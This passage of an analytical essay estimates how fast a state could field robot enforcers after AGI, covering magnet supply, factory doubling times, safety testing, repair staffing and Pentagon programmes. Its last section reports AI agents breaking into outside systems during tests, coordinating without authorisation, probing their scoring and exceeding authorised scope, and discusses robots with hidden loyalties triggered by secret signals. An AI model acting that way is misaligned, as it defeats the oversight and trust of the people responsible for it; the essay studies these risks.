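A reader who commented on Todd's post made a similar objection about manufacturing. A car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and a shortage at any of them can stop production. The reader thought robots had more in common with surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which people still build largely by hand, than with cars, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Twenty years seems too pessimistic for simple humanoids, because the reader had in mind a machine with 240 joint movements, more than four times as many as Atlas has, and because AgiBot and its rival Unitree already ship thousands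 of humanoids each.

Todd acknowledges much of this. He asks readers who know manufacturing to check the idea, warns that a single part could delay the whole build-up, and says the build-up could take much longer than five years. Without the car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligence could make the build-up two to ten times faster than any in history.

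Replacing human enforcers would take far fewer than the billion robots a year that Todd estimates. If his estimate were 300 times too high, the world would still make over three million a year. The estimate matters more for judging how soon robots could transform the economy.

### Magnets and export controls

Robot motors are small for their strength because they contain rare-earth magnets. Motors that run hot also need a little dysprosium or terbium to keep their magnets from weakening. China did 91% of the world's refining of key rare earths in 2024, according to *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026).

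In April 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for some rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks Musk said the rules had disrupted Optimus production. Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025) reported that Beijing wanted an assurance that Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes. China's magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes that May, 74% less than a year earlier, but recovered to 5,952 tonnes by December, according to Keen and Georges.

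The licensing rules are still in force. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which would require foreign companies to get a licence to re-export products containing Chinese rare earths and would ban exports to foreign armed forces altogether, according to The Nation Thailand's *China escalates rare earth controls to include mining technologies* (2025). China suspended the broader rules a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

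Tesla has started production despite the licences, so they have not stopped American robot makers, at least at today's small volumes. But supplies remain unreliable. CursDeGuvernare reports that China's magnet exports to the United States fell by 21% in August 2026, during the suspension.

A robot police force would need a modest amount of magnets. CursDeGuvernare gives a figure of about 4.5 kg per humanoid, which may be high because the article promotes an American rare-earth company. At that figure, three million humanoids would need 13,500 tonnes, or a little over two months of Chinese exports at the December 2025 rate. Todd's billion humanoids would need 63 years of exports. For a police force, getting China's permission to export the magnets is therefore a bigger obstacle than the amount needed, and China would probably be least willing to give permission for a rival's armed robots.

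An American government's own rules would also restrict its supply. In 2026 the Trump administration banned imports of Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, and from January 2027 the Pentagon will face tighter limits on buying Chinese magnets, according to NDTV Profit. The import ban cuts the government off from the Chinese companies that make almost all of today's humanoids, and replacing Chinese magnets will take time because it requires new mines, refineries and magnet plants elsewhere.

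A Chinese ruler would have the magnets, most of the humanoid makers and the fastest factory builders at home. The delay between human-level AI and robot enforcers ends as soon as one state can replace its human enforcers, so export controls could hold back an American robot force for years without lengthening the delay.

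## What happens once robots build robots

Robot factories would need people to run them until robots could staff both the factories and the mines, foundries and power stations that supply them. An industrial explosion could then begin, in which robots build factories that make more robots.

Forethought pictures a network of factories whose machines make parts for one another, so that the network as a whole can reproduce itself even if no single robot can. Several estimates suggest that such a network could double in about a year. But a robot police force is tiny compared with an economy, so a ruler might have enough robots before this growth was well under way.

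### From AI-directed workers to self-copying factories

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers. Cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work, so for a while AI could manage a factory better than any human but would still need people for the physical work. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that AI could monitor their work and advise them in real time. AI could also redesign whole production lines and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

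In their note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double what each worker makes. Top firms are about three times as productive as average ones, so better organisation might triple output again. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce by joining it. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to 10.

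That is probably too high. The gains overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers and own good machines, and AI can't immediately supply every firm with new machines. Binder estimates a much smaller gain in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), a technical post supporting his essay. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Twice as many workers would also need twice as many machines, unless the added workers used the existing ones at night.

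But even a modest gain would help a ruler. If gearbox makers doubled their output with the machines they already have, they could supply enough gearboxes for about a million humanoids a year instead of 500,000. Production workers could still refuse to build robot police, but AI that monitored their every movement would make it harder to work slowly unnoticed.

Factories then become autonomous as robots take over more physical tasks. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Forethought expects the first doublings under full automation to take about a year each.

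In Forethought's last stage, the machines become very small. Small things can reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area per gram for taking in material. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that the shortest doubling time for machines might also be days or weeks. One reader objected that living things grow quickly because they feed on ready-made compounds, while industry must extract materials from rock, which takes far more energy. In any case, a ruler who needed a few million robots would probably have them long before anyone built machines like these.

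### Two ways to get a doubling time of about a year

Forethought's preferred method asks how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of what they made minus the materials and services they bought. So

$$\text{doubling time} \approx \frac{\text{physical capital}}{\text{value added per year}} = \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}.$$

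(Forethought's note prints this fraction and the next one upside down and gives the amounts in billions, but its worked results agree with the versions here.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows the doubling. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and robots would cost something too, but they could keep the plants running all night. The biggest adjustment is for superhuman management, which Davidson and Hadshar think might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. Without that adjustment, which is the hardest to check, the estimate stays near two years.

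The ratio also leaves out compounding. New machines could start work before the two years were up, and if each started as soon as it was built, the doubling would take about 1.4 years. Wear would lengthen the doubling time, because some of the output would have to replace machines that had broken down.

Forethought's alternative method asks how soon a robot could earn its own price. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000, then

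$$\text{doubling time} \approx \frac{\text{cost of a robot}}{\text{earnings per year}} = \frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 5\ \text{months}.$$

A five-month doubling is too fast because the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A company normally spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of output. If the number of robots doubled every two years, the company would have to recover the cost five times as quickly. Even if the robot's whole $100,000 price were factory cost, the price would then rise to $500,000, and the robot would earn $480,000 in those two years. A two-year doubling is therefore just about affordable, while a five-month doubling would also require building factories in weeks. Free AI engineering could bring the cost back down, so Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at about a year with this method, but they trust it less.

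*AI 2027* gets a similar answer from the example of a modern car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues think superintelligent designers might eventually cut the doubling time to weeks or even hours, as fast as some living things. The car factory is weak evidence because a tonne of machine tools takes much more work to make than a tonne of cars. Todd's comparison of robots and cars has the same weakness.

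### Binder's estimate for a whole economy

A factory can't double alone, because it needs steel and the steelworks need electricity. Power stations require far more capital per dollar of output than most factories do. Binder traces these connections with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

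Binder uses American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He then looks for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. As *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) explains, that mix has to satisfy an equation of this form:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

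Here $x$ lists the output of every industry. $Ax$ is the materials and services the industries use up, $Dx$ replaces worn-out capital, and $gBx$ is the new capital they need to grow at rate $g$. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible $g$.

To illustrate the equation, suppose an economy has a single industry that spends 50 cents of every dollar of output on materials and 10 cents on repairs and replacements, leaving 40 cents for growth. If it takes 60 cents of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the economy can grow at a rate of $0.40/0.60 \approx 0.67$ a year and double in $\ln 2/0.67$ years, or just over a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and there would be nobody to run extra factories.

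| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, plants run for today's hours | 1.2 years |
| Everything reinvested, plants run as hard as in a national emergency | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with some output going to consumption | 2.2 years |

The consumption case uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. In a simpler calculation, Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

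Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. If an economy could grow at rate $r$ with no delay, a delay of $\tau$ years reduces its growth rate to $g$, where $g = re^{-g\tau}$. With $r = 0.8$, a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from ten months to 14, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 22. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings. Since builders use materials gradually, that corresponds to a construction time of about a year. Most factories today take one to two years.

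Binder finds that making robots and computer chips ten times more expensive would not change the growth rate much, because they would be a small part of what the economy has to copy. That also explains how a robot could pay for itself in six weeks while the economy took a year to double. The robot's owner could use the money to buy a second robot, but doubling the economy also requires building more steelworks and power stations.

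In Part 3, Binder looks at what would happen if companies stopped designing production around people. They could do without offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs, and buy cheap machines that wear out sooner. They could also go back to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used far more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, which would save money if robots made labour cheap. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder is confident about the offices but much less so about the rest, and methods from 1947 are untested across a modern economy.

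These figures all describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) works out the fastest way to change over without lowering living standards. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity, which Binder takes as the best single measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machine tools and builders, and factories might hire more people.

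The number of robots would grow much faster than electricity production because there are so few robots now. If plants ran around the clock, the model economy would have 20 million robots after about four years. Overall production would by then have doubled once or twice at best. This estimate is optimistic, since the model has a single planner who makes no mistakes and new factories that start work at once. But it shows that a state could have more than enough robots for a police force while most of its economy still depended on people.

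### Why a doubling time is not the delay

How long it takes to reach a given number of robots depends on the starting number as well as the doubling time. Growing from one million robots to 100 million takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ doublings, or 6.6 years if each takes a year. Reaching three million, roughly the size of a large state's police and armed forces, takes only 1.6 doublings.

Growth might also speed up as companies learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Call that number of doublings $k$, and let $T$ be the doubling time at the start. Multiplying the number of robots by $M$ then takes

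$$t = \frac{Tk}{\ln 2}\left(1 - M^{-1/k}\right).$$

If $T$ is one year and $k$ is 3 (the figure for the economy as a whole), reaching 100 million robots would take 3.4 years instead of 6.6.

A large initial investment is another way to save time. Suppose ordinary factories with human workers keep adding two million robots a year while the robots already in use double every year. The number of robots then grows as

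$$N(t) = \left(N_0 + \frac{S}{g}\right)e^{gt} - \frac{S}{g},$$

where $N_0$ is one million, $S$ is two million a year and $g$ is $\ln 2$.

| Starting from 1 million robots | 3 million | 30 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1.6 years | 4.9 years | 6.6 years |
| Growth rate doubles after every three doublings | 1.3 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Doubling every year, plus 2 million a year from ordinary factories | 0.6 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years |

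Faster learning saves the most time in reaching 100 million robots. In reaching three million, it saves only about three months because there isn't time to learn much, while the ordinary factories save a year. Those factories could supply the extra two million robots in a year even if no robots built robots. The middle column may be more realistic for a ruler who has to share output with private buyers. If the state got one robot in ten, the world would need 30 million before the state had three million.

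Binder finds a similar pattern for the economy. If investors put 13% of American GDP a year into a self-copying robot sector, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would double in about 12. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by about seven years because a smaller robot sector needs more time to grow large. So a government that invested heavily in robots early could shorten the delay considerably, even if it couldn't change the robot sector's own doubling time.

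These calculations leave out the years needed to develop a robot that can do the work. Doubling begins only once robots can do almost every job in the supply chain, which is much harder than guarding a gate. If the control software and hands took five years to develop after AGI, a one-year doubling time would not shorten those five years.

### What could slow the loop

Some jobs may resist automation. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call such jobs weak links and argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that these jobs would limit a growth explosion. This is much like Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. A car plant with fast robots at every station but one still makes cars only as fast as that station allows.

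Binder replies that automation frees workers to do whatever is left. If people are still needed for one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. At one doubling a year that takes more than four years, during which AI would probably learn to do the remaining task as well. This reply works well for tasks that almost anyone can learn, but less well if the remaining task is maintaining chip-making machines, because millions of former drivers couldn't learn that quickly, even with AI instructing them through earpieces. The few people who could do it would also be able to strike very effectively.

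Other economists have reached conclusions closer to Binder's. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough without automated production. Much of the apparent dispute over growth is about whether full automation will happen. Binder complains that most economists avoid this question. His example is a Nobel laureate's forecast that AI would add about 1% to American GDP in a decade, which essentially assumed that AI would stay as it was in 2023. He thinks that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that machines won't be able to do all the work.

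His calculation can't settle that. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. No such explosion has visibly started. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of an economic transformation and found no decisive evidence of one in July 2026. Either view would lead one to expect this before AGI.

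Slow adoption would delay the loop without changing its final speed. Binder thinks companies would adopt AI workers faster than they adopted cars or trains, because adding an AI worker would be more like hiring a skilled employee than adopting a technology that needs its own roads or rails. This argument is persuasive for software, which companies can install in a day. A factory owner who has just bought machines designed for human operators has more reason to wait, though a government in a hurry could pay to replace them.

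Governments could also ban the build-up or slow it with permit requirements. Binder doubts they could do so for long, since the profits would go to whichever country allowed it. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he makes the same argument about countries that choose to grow slowly. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year but one reinvested only half its output, the other would be about twice as large within two years. Regulation is an even weaker safeguard against a robot police force, because the government that writes the rules would also be buying the robots.

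#### Energy, minerals and chips

Binder expects oil to be the only resource that runs short, after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push the doubling time from one year towards two. One reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a solar panel needs one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make, so an economy that ran on today's panels couldn't double faster than that. Better panels or another source of power would relax the limit.

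Electricity supply would barely limit a robot police force. Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt, so three million robots would draw 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce.

Another reader pointed out that a new mine usually takes over a decade to get from exploration to a decision to build, then several more years to plan and construct. Forethought replied that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the economy to doubling every three years. If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years, so companies can start building eight times as much mining capacity at the start and have it ready when they need it. That would work if they knew where the ore was and could plan three years ahead, and AI might help with both.

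Advanced chips may be a harder case. In the discussion under Part 1, a reader argued that chip production could delay everything, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder answered that chips are only a small fraction of the capital the economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip plants than usual. But a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production, as Tesla has found with memory. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't looked at chips in detail and that a shortage might not show up in the tables if it were inside a larger industry. He also assumes that running an AI worker takes about as much computing as a human brain does, and accepts that growth would be much slower if it took a thousand times more.

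### Would authoritarian states expand faster?

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. With that advantage, such a government could build the most robots and dominate industry even if another country built AGI first.

A government that doesn't face elections can ease several limits on how fast robots build more robots. It can hold down consumption to reinvest more, seize land, ignore objections to a new mine or power station, and order companies to switch products. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and permissive regulation, will play a larger part if AI progress comes to depend on automating the whole chain of chip production,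 instead of on better software alone.

Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose a democracy gets AGI first and reinvests half its output, so that its economy doubles every 20 months. An authoritarian rival of the same size starts two years later, reinvests everything and doubles every year. Three years after it starts, the rival has caught up, with both economies eight times their original size. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

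History doesn't settle whether the advantage is real. A frightened democracy can mobilise too. In the Second World War, tank output grew much faster in the United States than in the Soviet Union, although the Soviet Union had been invaded and was losing factories. Dictators also waste a great deal of investment, and they find it harder to learn which factories are failing because officials are afraid to report bad news, though AI that monitored the factories directly might solve that problem. Some of China's advantages have nothing to do with how it is governed. Binder couldn't find reliable Chinese data but expects a somewhat faster doubling there than in the United States, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

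A late starter would also need AI good enough to run its factories, so the leading country could hold it back by keeping its best systems to itself. If that failed, the first state able to replace its human enforcers could well be one that reached AGI second, and its ruler might have more reason than most to do so.

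## Testing, repair and trust as limits on fielding robot enforcers

Even with three million robots in a warehouse, a ruler would want to know how often they fail and whose orders they would follow in a crisis before dismissing any officers. The ruler would also need people or machines to keep the robots running. Some of this work can start while the factories are still expanding, but having more robots speeds up only part of it.

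### How long it takes to show that a robot is safe

Engineers can find common faults in days. Rare ones are much harder to rule out. Suppose a robot has a probability $F$ of failing in any given hour. Its chance of getting through $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

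After $n$ hours with no failures, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this method to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show that they were at least that safe, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years. If the cars were safer, the estimate would take even longer because deaths would be rarer.

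For robot enforcers, a failure here means a serious injury to someone the robot had no reason to harm. The table shows how long a failure-free trial would have to last if the robots ran continuously.

| Standard to prove | Hours without a failure | One robot | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| Under 1 failure in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
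| Under 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |

A single failure during the trial would raise the hours required in the second row from 3 million to about 4.7 million. At one failure per million hours, which looks strict for a single robot, three million robots on duty around the clock would seriously injure about 72 people a day. The standard in the last row would allow about five a week, but 10,000 robots would need more than three years to prove that they met it. The full force could collect the same evidence in about four days, but the ruler would have to deploy it first.

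Extra robots also help only if they add new information. Running ten thousand robots for 12.5 days in June can't show how well they walk on ice, or which parts will wear out within a year. They all run the same software, so if it can't recognise a person in a wheelchair, every robot has that flaw, and the trial will expose it only if one of them encounters a wheelchair user. Some duties need to be tested by number of events rather than hours. Showing that fewer than one arrest in 100,000 ends in a death takes 300,000 arrests without a death, and time spent guarding a gate doesn't count towards that total.

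The formula also assumes that conditions next month will be like those in the trial. But people who face the robots every day will look for weaknesses. If someone discovers that a robot freezes when a child-sized doll blocks its path, the trick will work on every copy, and the robots could fail hundreds of times as often at the next demonstration. Developers can hire teams to attack the robots before they go into service, and AI could invent attacks in simulation, but a city's residents would have more time and more reason to look for weaknesses.

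Fixing a flaw then invalidates some of the test evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a system to be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning. Ten thousand robots would accumulate 1.68 million hours a week, so a developer who updated the software every week and counted only the hours on the latest version would never reach 3 million. A small update presumably leaves most of the old evidence relevant, but someone has to judge how much. Automated AI research would make this harder, since it could produce improvements much faster than trials could check them.

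A ruler could settle for less proof. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would cut the hours needed by more than three-quarters. They also urge developers to find better methods than test driving alone, though they doubt that any method would remove the uncertainty. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that putting imperfect cars on the road might help them match human drivers sooner, but warns that a bad crash could cause enough of a backlash to stop the industry. A dictator could censor reports of injuries caused by imperfect robots, but the officers working beside the robots would still see the injuries.

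### Who would repair the robots

Unmanned systems still need a lot of people. A large military drone needs pilots, camera operators, mechanics and analysts working in shifts. Small drones need fewer people each, but an army has far more of them. By mid-September 2026 the US Army had issued 10,000 small attack drones and was issuing another 30,000, enough to supply every squad, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. The officer in charge acknowledged that training was lagging. Platoons could fly the drones, but the Army still had to qualify pilots in the squads, who also need to practise against jamming. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) treats the number of people needed to operate thousands of uncrewed systems as an open question.

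AGI could take over much of the piloting, but someone or something would still have to mend the machines. If $N$ robots each work $h$ hours a week and need $m$ hours of skilled repair for every hour of work, then

$$\text{technicians} = \frac{N \times h \times m}{40},$$

assuming that each technician works 40 hours a week. Take three million robots that work 100 hours a week, and suppose, purely for illustration, that each needs an hour of repair for every 100 hours of work. The force would need 75,000 technicians. If it were an hour for every ten, the number would be 750,000, and the ruler would have replaced one large body of people with another a quarter of the size.

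The technicians could refuse to work, but this would hurt the ruler more slowly than a mutiny like the one in Petrograd, where the garrison changed sides within a day. Suppose robots break down at random, on average once every 500 working hours, or five weeks. If all repairs stopped, the share of robots still working after $t$ weeks would be $e^{-t/5}$, which is 82% after one week, 37% after five and 14% after ten. The ruler would have weeks to negotiate, arrest the organisers or bring in replacements, and longer with a stock of spare limbs. AI might also talk loyal but unskilled recruits through each repair, much as it might direct factory workers.

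On the other hand, technicians could resist without striking openly. A soldier who won't fire is easy to identify, but a bolt left loose on purpose looks just like a mistake. Cameras and AI supervisors would catch some of this sabotage, but they would be less likely to catch a skilled technician who knew which faults take a month to appear.

Robots could eventually repair one another. They could probably change batteries and whole limbs in the barracks early on, since this is fairly simple if the maker has designed for it. Rebuilding the gearbox inside a limb takes the kind of dexterity robots are furthest from having, so people would still have to do it. They would end up in a small number of workshops, where a ruler could choose them carefully and watch them closely. But if a few hundred of them walked out of the only workshop that rebuilds hip joints, the whole force would eventually run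 out of working ones.

### What happened to Replicator

Armed forces often take years to turn a working machine into units that can use it. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, including small drones that carry warheads. That October, the analyst Bill Greenwalt warned Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system could act that fast only in very limited circumstances and outside its normal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. Replicator had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline. T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, agreed that his team had supplied hundreds of drones but suggested that thousands more were on contract, according to the news site DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified (Washington Times, 2025).

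Replicator's successors have moved faster. In 2025 the Pentagon handed the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under its Special Operations Command. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a different office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up in July 2026, supplied American forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems this year. Those figures exclude the Army's 10,000 small drones. Most of these machines are simple, and none has to make arrests. Still, the Pentagon went from hundreds of drones to many thousands in about a year, and funding and attention changed much more than the technology did. Replicator's slow start is therefore weak evidence that a determined government would take as long.

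Organising the people who work with the machines is taking longer. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced new career paths for specialists in autonomy and an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to exist by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later the Pentagon was folding Replicator's successor group into another task force. It planned to spend nearly $55 billion on the group, but Congress had not yet approved the money (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*). An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the new command only two months after Hegseth's announcement (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb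 it (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues 2026, *AI and International Security*).

### Rules on testing

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets conditions for the US military's autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires a system to work as intended in realistic use, stay within a limited area, let people shut it down and resist manipulation by an enemy. In addition to the normal weapons review, some systems need approval from a group of senior officials that includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Because the directive applies to the military, robot police would need rules of their own.

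In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, asked whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks of friendly fire and civilian deaths.

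Some existing safeguards are already weak. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but the staffing figure applies to the whole department.

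Human review may also limit how much AI can speed up this work. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If AI wrote most of a robot's control software, reviewers could easily fall behind, as they did at Anthropic. A government could have AI review the code instead, which would be quicker, but the government would then have to trust the AI reviewer.

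### Would a ruler in a hurry skip the tests?

A government could probably remove some of the rules that limit its use of robot enforcers, since most are policies it sets for itself and can change. The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration police, forbids arrests and searches based solely on the output of an AI system. In September 2026 the department gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer has to document the reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule.

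Militaries can have good reasons to field weapons quickly. In a September memo on weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. The memo provides for interim approvals while the paperwork continues and for legal reviews within ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Soldiers under attack from drones are better off with a decent weapon now than a perfect one next year. The same reasoning would appeal to a ruler who expected a revolt next month and was deciding whether to field imperfect robot enforcers.

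Buyers could also run their own tests. A Senate committee's draft of the annual US defence bill would give a proposed robotics command the authority to test its own systems in realistic conditions, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could save months, but the people who most want a robot to pass would be deciding whether it had.

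A ruler who skipped the tests would bear some of the risk. Gallego (2026) warns that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, hoping that an ally would then restrict American access to its bases. At home, a resistance movement or a foreign intelligence service could try to trick robots into attacking the ruler's soldiers. One such attack might turn the army against the ruler faster than an order to fire on a crowd would.

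A single flaw could disable every robot at once, which rarely happens to a human police force. If the ruler had already dismissed the officers, nobody would be left to protect the ruler. A ruler who fielded untested robots would therefore have a strong reason to keep the officers in reserve for a year or two. Robots might then appear on the streets much earlier, but the ruler would depend on human enforcers for almost as long as if the robots had been tested first. The robots would accumulate operating hours during that time, so the period would serve much the same purpose as a trial before deployment.

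Robots would need much less testing for guard duty than for arrests. After a few weeks of trials, a ruler could sensibly deploy robots that watch a fence and call for help, and spend years testing the ones that make arrests.

### Could a ruler trust the machines?

Even a robot that never broke down might not be loyal. Someone could hack it, or an engineer could have trained it to have a hidden loyalty to someone else and act on it at a critical moment. It could also exceed its orders without any tampering.

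AI companies ran into the problem of trust in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack after communicating without authorisation, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how they were being scored. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Lack of trust was the only reason for the delay, since the model was close to release and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to sell it.

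These systems went beyond the limits of a task while working on it, without trying to overthrow anyone, and a robot force could do the same. Robots ordered to keep a square empty might start detaining people at home because they seemed likely to go there. A ruler might not mind that, but would strongly object if the robots detained a general whose troops were crossing the square. However, the companies gave their agents a lot of freedom and powerful tools, which a robot guarding a fence doesn't need. Simpler software would be easier to predict, but a force of simple robots would need more people to direct it.

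Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with because trials are almost useless against them. The $3/n$ rule works only for failures that could happen in any hour, and a robot that obeyed until it received a secret signal would pass a trial of any length. Investigators could examine the training data and software for signs of tampering, or try to provoke disloyal behaviour with fake signals, though they would have to guess the real signal. If they used AI systems from the same developer to help, those systems might have the same hidden loyalty.

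A hacker who stole the means of sending software updates could turn every robot against the ruler at once. A mutiny among human soldiers usually has to spread from one regiment to the next, which gives the ruler some chance to contain it. An emergency off switch would help against a hacked force, but whoever controlled the switch could disarm the ruler.

Rulers have long had similar worries about people, and many have split their forces into rival services so that no single commander could overthrow them. A ruler could do the same with robots by buying from several developers and keeping their networks separate. Each type of robot would then need its own trials, spare parts and technicians, which would add to the delay. Keeping a small human guard with the means to destroy the robots would be cheaper, but the ruler would then depend on the guard.

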